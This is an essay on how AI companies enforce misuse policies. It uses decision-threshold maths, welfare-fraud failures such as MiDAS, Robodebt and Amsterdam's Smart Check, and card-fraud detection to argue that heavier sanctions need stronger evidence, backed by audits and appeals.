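Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. The same doctor will want to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic. Pauker and Kassirer turned this intuition into a formula in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria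 Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*

The formula works for accusations too. Let p be the probability that a person is guilty, B the harm averted by acting against a guilty person, and C the harm done by acting against an innocent one. On average, acting averts p × B of harm and causes (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, which means when

p > C / (C + B)

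Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusing a request does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents 10,000 units if the user is dangerous. The company should then refuse whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. In the earlier example of 100 million users, only 0.9% of the classifier's flags were correct, but that is still about 90 times the threshold. It would be outrageous for a benefits agency to stop people's payments on such weak evidence.

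Suppose a police visit, by contrast, does 5,000 units of harm to an innocent person, whose family may watch officers search the house. The company has already refused the request, so only the further benefit of the visit counts. If that is another 10,000 units, the threshold is 5,000 / 15,000, or about 33%. The classifier's flags fall far short of this, and so do the flags that survived a good second check, since only 15% of them were correct.

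So the objection succeeds for refusals, because high stakes justify minor interventions on weak evidence. They don't justify every sanction a company might impose on the same evidence.

Nobody knows B. It depends on how many people an attack would hurt and how likely the user was to carry it out, and a company has to guess both.

| Guess at B | Chance of guilt needed to refuse (C = 1) | Chance of guilt needed for a police visit (C = 5,000) |
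|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

With the highest guess, the rule would send the police to everyone the classifier flagged, including about 100,000 innocent people. Anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can use the rule to justify almost any sanction on almost any suspicion. The refusal column is much less troubling, because refusing on weak evidence looks reasonable for every guess in the range.

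The estimate of C, the harm done by a refusal, can also be wrong. Someone refused help with planning a holiday loses a minute, but a biologist refused help during an outbreak may lose days of useful work. If a refusal did her 100 units of harm, the threshold would rise to about 1%, and the classifier's flags would no longer quite meet it.

Medicine and AI enforcement also differ in who decides how much each harm counts. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the decision-maker weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In medicine, the decision-maker can be the patient, who will experience both. An AI company weighs harm to one stranger against harm to others, and may weigh both against its own reputation.

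Even when the rule favours acting, it doesn't give a company any reason to hide what it did or ignore an appeal. A company that acts on such weak evidence needs good redress more than a cautious enforcer does. Much of what AI companies enforce also has nothing to do with mass death, and B may be quite small when, for example, Anthropic closes an account for being in the wrong country.

### What if dangerous users go elsewhere?

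Dana couldn't take her unemployment claim to a rival government. But a criminal banned by one AI company can try another, buy access from a reseller or download an open model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. No company monitors what he does with that model if he runs it on his own computer.

Some attackers already work this way. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model work through an attack and was originally designed for security testers like Omar. The NCSC said attackers were combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through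 which other software uses a model. Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, in a breach at the European Commission in October.

Someone who buys access to Claude from a reseller is still using Claude, so Anthropic can catch them if its detection improves, but it can do nothing about someone running an open model at home.

The open models are also good enough to be useful. Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model, was released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In an independent evaluation described by Lawfare, a website about law and national security, it performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports that by June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was warning that open models could soon approach the cyber abilities of Anthropic's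 Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber.

When banned attackers move to other models, which is called displacement, a ban prevents less harm and so needs a higher probability of misuse to justify it. Djulbegovic and colleagues make the equivalent point about medicine, where a less effective treatment needs a higher probability of disease to justify it. Suppose a ban does 500 units of harm to an innocent user who relies on the account for work, and averts 10,000 units if the user is dangerous. The ban is then justified if the chance that the user is dangerous is above about 5%. If four out of five banned attackers find equally good help elsewhere, the ban averts only 2,000 units on average, and the threshold rises to 20%. A flag that survived the good second check, with its 15% chance of being correct, would justify the ban without displacement but not with it.

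Displacement also makes the classifier's flags less reliable. If half the dangerous users in the earlier example left for open models, the classifier would flag about 475 dangerous users instead of 950. It would still flag 100,000 innocent people, so the share of correct flags would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%. The company might call the fall in detected misuse a success, even though the attackers were still active.

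When a user can switch to another model, a referral to the police loses less of its value than a ban, because the police can stop a person whichever model he uses. But the police need a tip, and a company can't supply one about someone who has left its service.

The NCSC's report doesn't prove that bans drove attackers to other models. Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September 2026, just before or during the rise, but the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the frameworks being widely available. The attackers may never have had accounts with Anthropic or OpenAI.

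Some people who are blocked stay on the same service, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did by opening a second ChatGPT account. Even a serious attacker who leaves may have to use a weaker model for a while, which gives defenders time to fix the flaws that a stronger model would have found. Blocking is therefore most valuable where the strongest models can do something that the alternatives can't.

Most of the attacks in the NCSC's report weren't like that. The agency said the tools gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't already get, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools did make attacks faster and cheaper. Updating a hospital's software may protect it from such attacks better than a stricter classifier at an AI company would.

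Adversaries make speed and some secrecy more important in policing AI misuse than in enforcing welfare rules. But they are a poor reason to tolerate more false accusations, because the people most able to escape a ban are often the ones it was meant to stop.

### Who profits when the system is wrong?

When MiDAS accused someone of fraud, Michigan demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of 400%. A person who had received $10,000 could owe $50,000 plus interest. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that the state's penalty and interest fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million around a year after MiDAS started. The fund later reached $155 million.

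Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, argues that the state enriched itself through false accusations. The fund's growth doesn't prove that officials wanted innocent people to pay, and some of the money presumably came from real fraud. But an agency under financial pressure had little reason to investigate why it was collecting so much money.

AI companies have nearly the opposite problem. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers whose accounts it later restricted or closed for breaking its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It expected that share to shrink as it tightened enforcement, and warned investors that this could slow its growth.

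EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports revenue of $33.242 billion for those nine months, so the rule-breakers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Most of them may not have been dangerous, because the estimate covers breaches of commercial terms as well as usage policies. It also includes only customers whom Anthropic identified.

Anthropic therefore keeps earning money from any attacker it fails to notice, while the attacker's victims bear most of the harm. On their own, these incentives should lead Anthropic to enforce too little.

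The pressure varies by customer, though. Suppose a missed attack would cost a company $10 million in damages, as in the earlier example about police reports. If the company cared only about money, it would ban a customer when the chance of an attack multiplied by $10 million exceeded what the customer would have paid. It would ban someone who pays $240 a year once the chance reached about 1 in 42,000, but wouldn't ban a business that pays $1 million a year until the chance passed 1 in 10. The same company could therefore be too harsh on Omar and too lenient with a large customer.

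Money is also not the only influence. Anthropic's bans rose sharply in early 2026 despite the lost revenue, and companies gain from some enforcement, such as banning rivals who copy their models.

Liability can push a company much further towards over-enforcement. Under the calculation above, a company that owes nothing for a missed attack never has a financial reason to ban a customer. If it expects to pay $1 billion in damages, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack puts even the million-dollar customer at risk of a ban. OpenAI already faces this kind of pressure from the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

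Politics can have the same effect. In the Netherlands, benefits officials had to meet a savings target after an outcry over one gang's fraud. A government that reacted to an AI-assisted attack by setting AI companies a target for bans would create much of the same pressure. But if AI companies face neither such a target nor heavy liability, the welfare cases are weak evidence that they will accuse too many people.

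### Do we only hear about the disasters?

The four main cases are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such systems fail. No one has a reliable count of the comparable systems governments have run. Four failures would be one in 500 if there have been 2,000 systems, but one in five if there have been 20.

The bias runs in both directions. Some failures stay hidden for years, as the Dutch fraud list did, and there may be other systems whose victims paid and never learned that thousands of people had received the same letter.

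The AI companies' evidence has the reverse problem, because the companies choose which cases to publish. The comparison is therefore between governments at their worst and companies at something like their best.

A better test is to ask why some automated system that monitors huge numbers of people for rare wrongdoing has caused much less damage. Payment-card fraud detection is a good candidate. Because we chose it for causing less damage, we can't use it to estimate how often such systems succeed, but we can look for the features that seem to keep its false alarms from ruining people.

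### Card fraud and its false alarms

Before a bank approves a card payment, a classifier usually checks whether the payment looks suspicious. Fraud is rare. In three years of data from the Spanish bank BBVA, about one card transaction in 7,400 was reported as fraudulent use of a card number. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) used this data in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* to compare the bank's existing detector with their own.

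Wedge and colleagues tested the detectors on 1.85 million payments made with cards that had suffered at least one fraud. BBVA's system caught about 89% of the fraudulent payments, but only 11.66% of its flags were correct. The other 289,124 flags were on legitimate payments. On ordinary cards, where fraud is much rarer, the share of wrong flags could well be higher. For the industry as a whole, they cite an estimate that one flag in five is correct, and another that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the past year.

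A false discovery share of 88% is about as bad as that of MiDAS, where Michigan later reversed 85% of unappealed fraud findings. But a wrongly declined card payment usually causes only brief embarrassment, and the customer can try again or use another card. People wrongly accused by MiDAS could be billed for five times the benefits in dispute.

The bank also loses money on its false alarms, which gives it a reason to reduce them that Michigan lacked. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half the wrongly blocked payments would never go through on that card, so the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on them. On that assumption, false alarms cost BBVA about €319,000 in the test, while the frauds it missed cost €125,000 in refunds.

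Their new detector at first reduced false alarms to 53,592, but it missed more of the expensive frauds, and the total cost rose from €445,000 to €678,000. They then made it account for the size of each payment, so that it would block a large payment on weaker evidence than a small one. False alarms rose to 133,254, still less than half BBVA's number, and the total cost fell to €255,000. This applies the medical rule to payments, with the advantage that the bank knows B because the transaction records it.

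Banks can also find out quickly whether they were right. A customer knows whether she tried to buy a television in Madrid, and if she didn't, she has no reason to protect the thief. Other checks can be nearly as fast. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) tested a system called Daredevil, which asks a person to scan their physical card with a phone. Across 310 scans of 105 genuine cards, the system wrongly flagged seven scans. Six of those errors disappeared when the cards were scanned again. The system kept rejecting the remaining card, and its owner would have been in the same position as the biologist whose harmless questions repeatedly set off a classifier.

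Customers also reveal frauds that the bank missed. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) reports that many victims, including some of its own researchers, discovered the fraud when they saw an unfamiliar payment on a statement. BBVA staff used customers' complaints together with the detector's scores to decide which payments had been fraudulent, according to *Credit card fraud detection through parenclitic network analysis* (2017), so the bank could count the frauds its software had missed as well as its false alarms.

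Finally, the bank usually bears the loss. The British consumer group Which? reports that victims of unauthorised fraud almost always get their money back. Banks therefore have a financial reason to avoid both kinds of error, since they pay refunds when they miss fraud and lose fees and customers when they block too many legitimate payments.

British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to the industry body UK Finance (2026). That was 70p of every £1 criminals tried to steal this way (Payment Expert, 2026), though the figure depends on the banks' own count of what they stopped.

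### Where the banks' method fails

Asking the customer to confirm a payment catches fraud only if she knows something is wrong. In authorised push payment fraud, a scammer persuades the victim to send the money herself, perhaps for a fake investment, so she says yes when the bank asks whether she meant to make the payment.

These scams are growing. Payment Expert reports that British losses to unauthorised fraud fell 5% in 2025, to £703.4 million, while losses to authorised push payment fraud rose 19%, to £576.4 million. That is a fall of about £37 million and a rise of about £92 million. Criminals may have switched from one method to the other, or the scams may have grown for separate reasons. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) likewise found that stronger identity checks still worked against the frauds they were designed for, while manipulation of payers was increasing.

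The rules on who bears losses are also weaker here. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund victims of these scams up to £85,000, and Seers reported for Reuters that no other country requires this. Banks refunded 88% of the losses covered by the rules in the first year, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. But more than a third of victims told Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2025) that they had received nothing, and around half of those had never asked for a refund. Across the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of such scams, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*.

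### How much of this do AI companies have?

| Feature of card fraud detection | Does AI misuse policing have it? |
|---|---|
| The first response is mild | Yes, when the company refuses a request or uses a weaker model. No, when it bans or reports someone |
| The customer can quickly confirm the truth | Only when the question is whether someone else used the account |
| The enforcer learns what it missed | Rarely, because an attack's victims may not know which model the attacker used |
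| The enforcer pays when it misses something | Not reliably, though the lawsuits against OpenAI may change this |
| The enforcer pays for false alarms | Partly, through lost subscriptions, but one small customer costs it little |

Refusals are quite similar to declined card payments. They are quick, do little harm and are often easy to work around, so a high share of mistakes can be tolerable. For bans and police reports, the welfare cases remain the closer comparison, despite the difference in stakes, because a mistake does a lot of harm and the company can't easily discover it.

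Banks looking for card fraud treat the customer as a possible victim and ask her what happened, but when they look for money laundering, they treat her as a possible criminal and may close her account without explanation, as described earlier.

AI companies sometimes deal with victims too. If a hacker takes over Omar's account and uses it to write ransomware, the company can ask Omar whether the requests were his. If he says no and can prove who he is, the company has good reason to believe him. In most misuse cases, though, nobody disputes who typed the message. The company wants to know what the user intends, and an attacker will give the same reassuring answer as an honest user.

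## Would human review or better design prevent these failures?

If a company can't rely on what a user says about his intentions, it can have an employee study the evidence before punishing him. This is the usual remedy for automated mistakes, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard "every regime relies on". But when Google reported the father who had photographed his son's infection, its process included a human check that didn't catch the classifier's mistake.

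One possible reason is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its advice even when the advice is wrong. Suppose an investigator opens Omar's file and sees "92% likely malicious" above his messages. His code for breaking into a client's server now looks like proof of an attack, although a security tester would write the same code.

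### What people do with a machine's advice

How a system presents its advice can matter a great deal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law each post broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw one recommended law with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. Each person with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

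| What the AI showed | Correct choices when the AI was right | Correct choices when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The small difference when the AI was right could be chance, but the 28-point difference when it was wrong is too large to be chance. On these figures, a single recommendation gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Flags for rare misuse are usually right far less often than that, so an investigator would probably do better with arguments for and against Omar than with a score. However, the median decision took 236 seconds with the arguments, compared with 204 seconds with a single recommendation.

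Reviewers also find some mistakes much harder to spot than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The participants caught 82% of the simple copying errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A reviewer in Dana's benefits agency might likewise notice a mistyped wage but miss that dividing by 26 was the wrong method.

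Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this group rejected its figures less often, although their overall accuracy didn't fall. A company should therefore be careful about requiring Omar's investigator to justify clearing him in writing if confirming the flag takes one click.

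Training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public had taken the test three years earlier, so training may not explain the whole gap. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure counts anyone who kept their first answer, whatever the reason.

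Experienced professionals may not correct a model's bias, even when warned about it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed a model that ignored gender and nationality. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

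Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people reviewing AI-made video adverts rejected 153 of the 187 flags from a pronunciation checker, so they didn't automatically accept the software's output.

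The strongest counter-evidence comes from child protection in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a randomised trial covering 4,752 children referred to the authorities. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, with no evidence that racial disparities had widened. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann and Fitzpatrick) found that caseworkers seldom changed their decisions to match the scores, partly because they thought the tool lacked context.

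These workers could check the score against case records and their own professional knowledge. Someone who sees only a flagged message and has ten seconds to judge it is much less able to tell whether the flag is correct, even if the company can truthfully say that a person reviewed the case.

### Michigan's second review

Michigan's experience shows that such a statement can mean little. In 2016 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone. The next year it began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but staff had also worked on. It reported that by May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

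It is hard to tell how much the staff had done. In May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said only that the cases had "some level of staff involvement". In its final figures that August, it described cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator "for further review or action". That description could cover both an investigator who telephoned the employer and one who followed the computer's logic tree to the end.

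In the final count, the agency reversed fraud findings in 44% of the 22,589 cases that involved an investigator, compared with 85% of those the computer had resolved. Investigators may have prevented some mistakes, but the comparison can't show how many, because the computer may have sent them a different kind of case. Even with investigators involved, the agency reversed almost 10,000 fraud findings.

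Most of the reversals counted by May corrected errors caused by averaging wages, and an investigator working from the same average would tend to reach the same wrong answer as the computer. In another 15%, the agency had learned something new by contacting the claimant after the decision, and in 7.5% it had received relevant information after the decision but hadn't yet considered it. A human reviewer can correct mistakes like these, but only by looking for evidence that the computer didn't have.

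### Would a second AI model help?

A second AI model could check Omar's flag in seconds, never gets tired and costs far less than an investigator. But it might make the same mistake as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten AI models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

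n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than five. The overlap was greater among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

Changing the type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions, and found that both made mistakes in the same places. The models were grading work against set criteria, not detecting misuse, so the overlap in errors between misuse classifiers could be larger or smaller.

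A second model can't correct a bad rule if it applies the same rule. It helps more if it sees different evidence, such as the rest of the conversation, and if the company first tests both models on cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of such cases to find the mistakes that judges share.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to prevent these failures through better design. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making this choice at the time, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

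Smart Check's developers chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and it didn't use gender, nationality or age. If Smart Check flagged an application, an employee checked whether the case was worth investigating, a colleague investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* adds that the city gave staff training and written instructions to reduce automation bias.

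The city also consulted widely. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Criticism from the Participation Council, a 15-member group of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate.

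In the first tests, on past applications, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. These figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analysed the model and data the city disclosed. When the city tested its caseworkers in the same way, it found the opposite pattern, with more mistakes against women and Dutch nationals.

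Whether the model was biased against Dutch or non-Dutch applicants depended on which error rate was used. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the original model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But among the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch had done nothing wrong. If the true rate of problem applications differs between two groups, correcting one of these gaps tends to widen the other.

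The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants from each group for investigation. It retrained the model, weighting past cases differently according to the applicant's nationality, and the gap between groups almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

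A plausible reason the model flagged too many applicants is that more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. Requiring a higher score for a flag would have reduced the number of flags. Nobody has explained the new bias as convincingly, and some of it may have been chance, since there were only 1,600 applications.

Some of the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a system with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, even though its tests had shown that they were biased too.

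Smart Check is good evidence that careful design and consultation can't guarantee a fair or accurate model. It also shows the value of counting mistakes during a pilot. Amsterdam discovered the problem within 1,600 applications, whereas Michigan let MiDAS decide fraud cases alone for almost two years.

### What governments changed

The royal commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in Australian government services and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on the framework in November 2024. The auditing body may matter more than any new rule, because the scheme's income averaging was already unlawful and officials had hidden legal advice that it was.

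The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who receives essential benefits or who must pay them back. Article 14 requires that high-risk systems be overseen by people who can guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems.

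The Act might not have covered the worst of the older cases. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's averaging and probably MiDAS's logic trees. Its rules on benefit systems also don't apply to a company that bans its own customers.

In Britain, an MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals had been upheld, and how results differed between groups. The department answered on 22 October 2026 that it doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The word "directly" leaves open whether a model helps choose claims that an employee then refers. The department gave no error rates but reported a commitment to save £14.6 billion from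 fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31. Savings targets also drove Robodebt and the Dutch crackdown.

Some American states are turning to automation under similar pressure. The federal government will penalise states that make too many errors in food-stamp payments, and some states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to look for mistakes in applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). The software checks applications before the state pays, so people are less likely to be asked to repay money they have already spent, but a false alarm could still delay a family's food stamps.

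### Heavier sanctions need better evidence

AI companies could adopt several safeguards without waiting for a law. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from welfare agencies and laboratory experiments, so their effect on policing AI misuse is uncertain.

The simplest safeguard against amplified error is to match the sanction to the strength of the evidence. Under the decision rule in the previous section, a classifier's flag can justify refusing a request but not calling the police. Before suspending Omar for more than a few hours, an employee should read the whole conversation and look for evidence that the classifier didn't have. A permanent ban should require even stronger evidence, such as a link to known criminals or a clear record of attacks.

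The rule would let some dangerous users keep their accounts longer. It would also need an exception for emergencies, since a single conversation containing a detailed threat to attack a school tomorrow may justify calling the police. Michigan's figures show why the rule should specify what evidence a reviewer must find. If it only required human involvement, the company could comply by having an employee click "confirm".

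### How to audit a ban system

A company can learn how often its bans are wrong by checking a random sample of them, including bans that nobody appealed. Suppose it picks 1,000 bans at random, experienced reviewers study each file, and they conclude that 120 were wrong. The error share is 12%. Another random thousand would give a slightly different result, and the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

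where p is the error share and n is the size of the sample. With p = 0.12 and n = 1,000, the margin is about 0.02, or 2 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 10% and 14%. If the company had banned a million accounts, that would mean 100,000 to 140,000 wrong bans.

At half an hour per file, this audit would take 500 hours of work, which a large AI company could easily staff. The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of bans. A sample of 100 files would give a margin of about 6 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,000 files.

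The margin of error covers only sampling error. If the reviewers wrongly cleared 5% of the users who deserved their bans, only about 74 of the 120 apparent mistakes would be real. If instead they couldn't decide about another 200 users, perhaps because nobody could establish what those users intended, the share of mistaken bans could be from 12% to 32%, before allowing for sampling error.

Automation bias could distort the audit as well. The company should hide the original decision from the reviewers and mix in accounts it didn't ban, so they can't assume every file belongs to an offender. It should also draw a separate sample of users banned for cybersecurity or biology. Otherwise most of the 1,000 accounts might belong to spammers, and the company would learn little about people like Omar.

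Random checks of unflagged use are much less informative. In the earlier example of 100 million users, the classifier missed 50 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged users would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any of those 50, and employees would have to read all 1,000 people's private conversations. The company would learn more by having testers send requests it knows to be dangerous and counting how many get through, although testers can try only the tricks they think of.

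Publishing the results makes them harder for managers to ignore, and overall error rates give attackers little help. Outsiders may also notice what the company missed, as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam's parents. But publication gives a company a reason to define mistakes narrowly, for example by leaving out harmless requests that it meant to block. The company and an outside auditor should therefore agree on the definition before the count begins. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that anti-fraud agencies should also audit how their staff use AI scores, which would help show whether human review is useful.

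### Suspensions, appeals and the power to stop

Suspending an account before banning it permanently makes a wrong decision easier to undo. The company can block Omar at once but keep his files until he has had a fair chance to respond. Keeping the files takes some storage and gives an attacker little, since the account stays blocked. Omar still can't work while he waits, so the company needs a review deadline of days, or hours for people who depend on the service for their jobs.

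Reviewing every suspension would be very expensive. At half an hour each, Anthropic would have needed about 5,700 full-time employees to review all 11.4 million of its bans from the first half of 2026, but only about 200 to review the 398,000 appeals. Reviewing only appeals is a reasonable compromise if the company tells people clearly how to appeal, and it can use random audits to estimate how many innocent users never appeal.

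Independent appeals address a different weakness, which is that a company may not want to admit its mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe could examine few of the suspensions users brought to it, and platforms don't have to obey its decisions. An independent body for AI bans would therefore need the power to see the evidence and restore the account. It would also need staff whom companies could trust with dangerous material, which would make it slow and expensive, so it makes most sense for serious cases, such as a permanent ban that ends someone's livelihood.

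Appeals can't stop a faulty system if each successful appeal helps only the person who brought it, as happened with Robodebt. When an appeal exposes a bad rule, someone should have the duty to find everyone else the rule affected and the authority to end its use.

That person may need to be an outsider. Amsterdam stopped its own pilot, but Sweden's social insurance agency gave up a fraud model only after journalists reported that it was discriminatory and the data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. A company could also commit in advance to suspending automated bans whenever an audit put the error share clearly above 8%. The result of 12%, give or take 2 points, would then leave managers little room to argue.

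Switching off an automated system is riskier in misuse policing than it was in Amsterdam, where caseworkers could take over the next morning. No workforce could replace a classifier that screens millions of messages for weapons research, and switching it off might let a dangerous answer through. But the company can keep refusing the requests that the classifier flags while it stops banning or reporting people for those requests.
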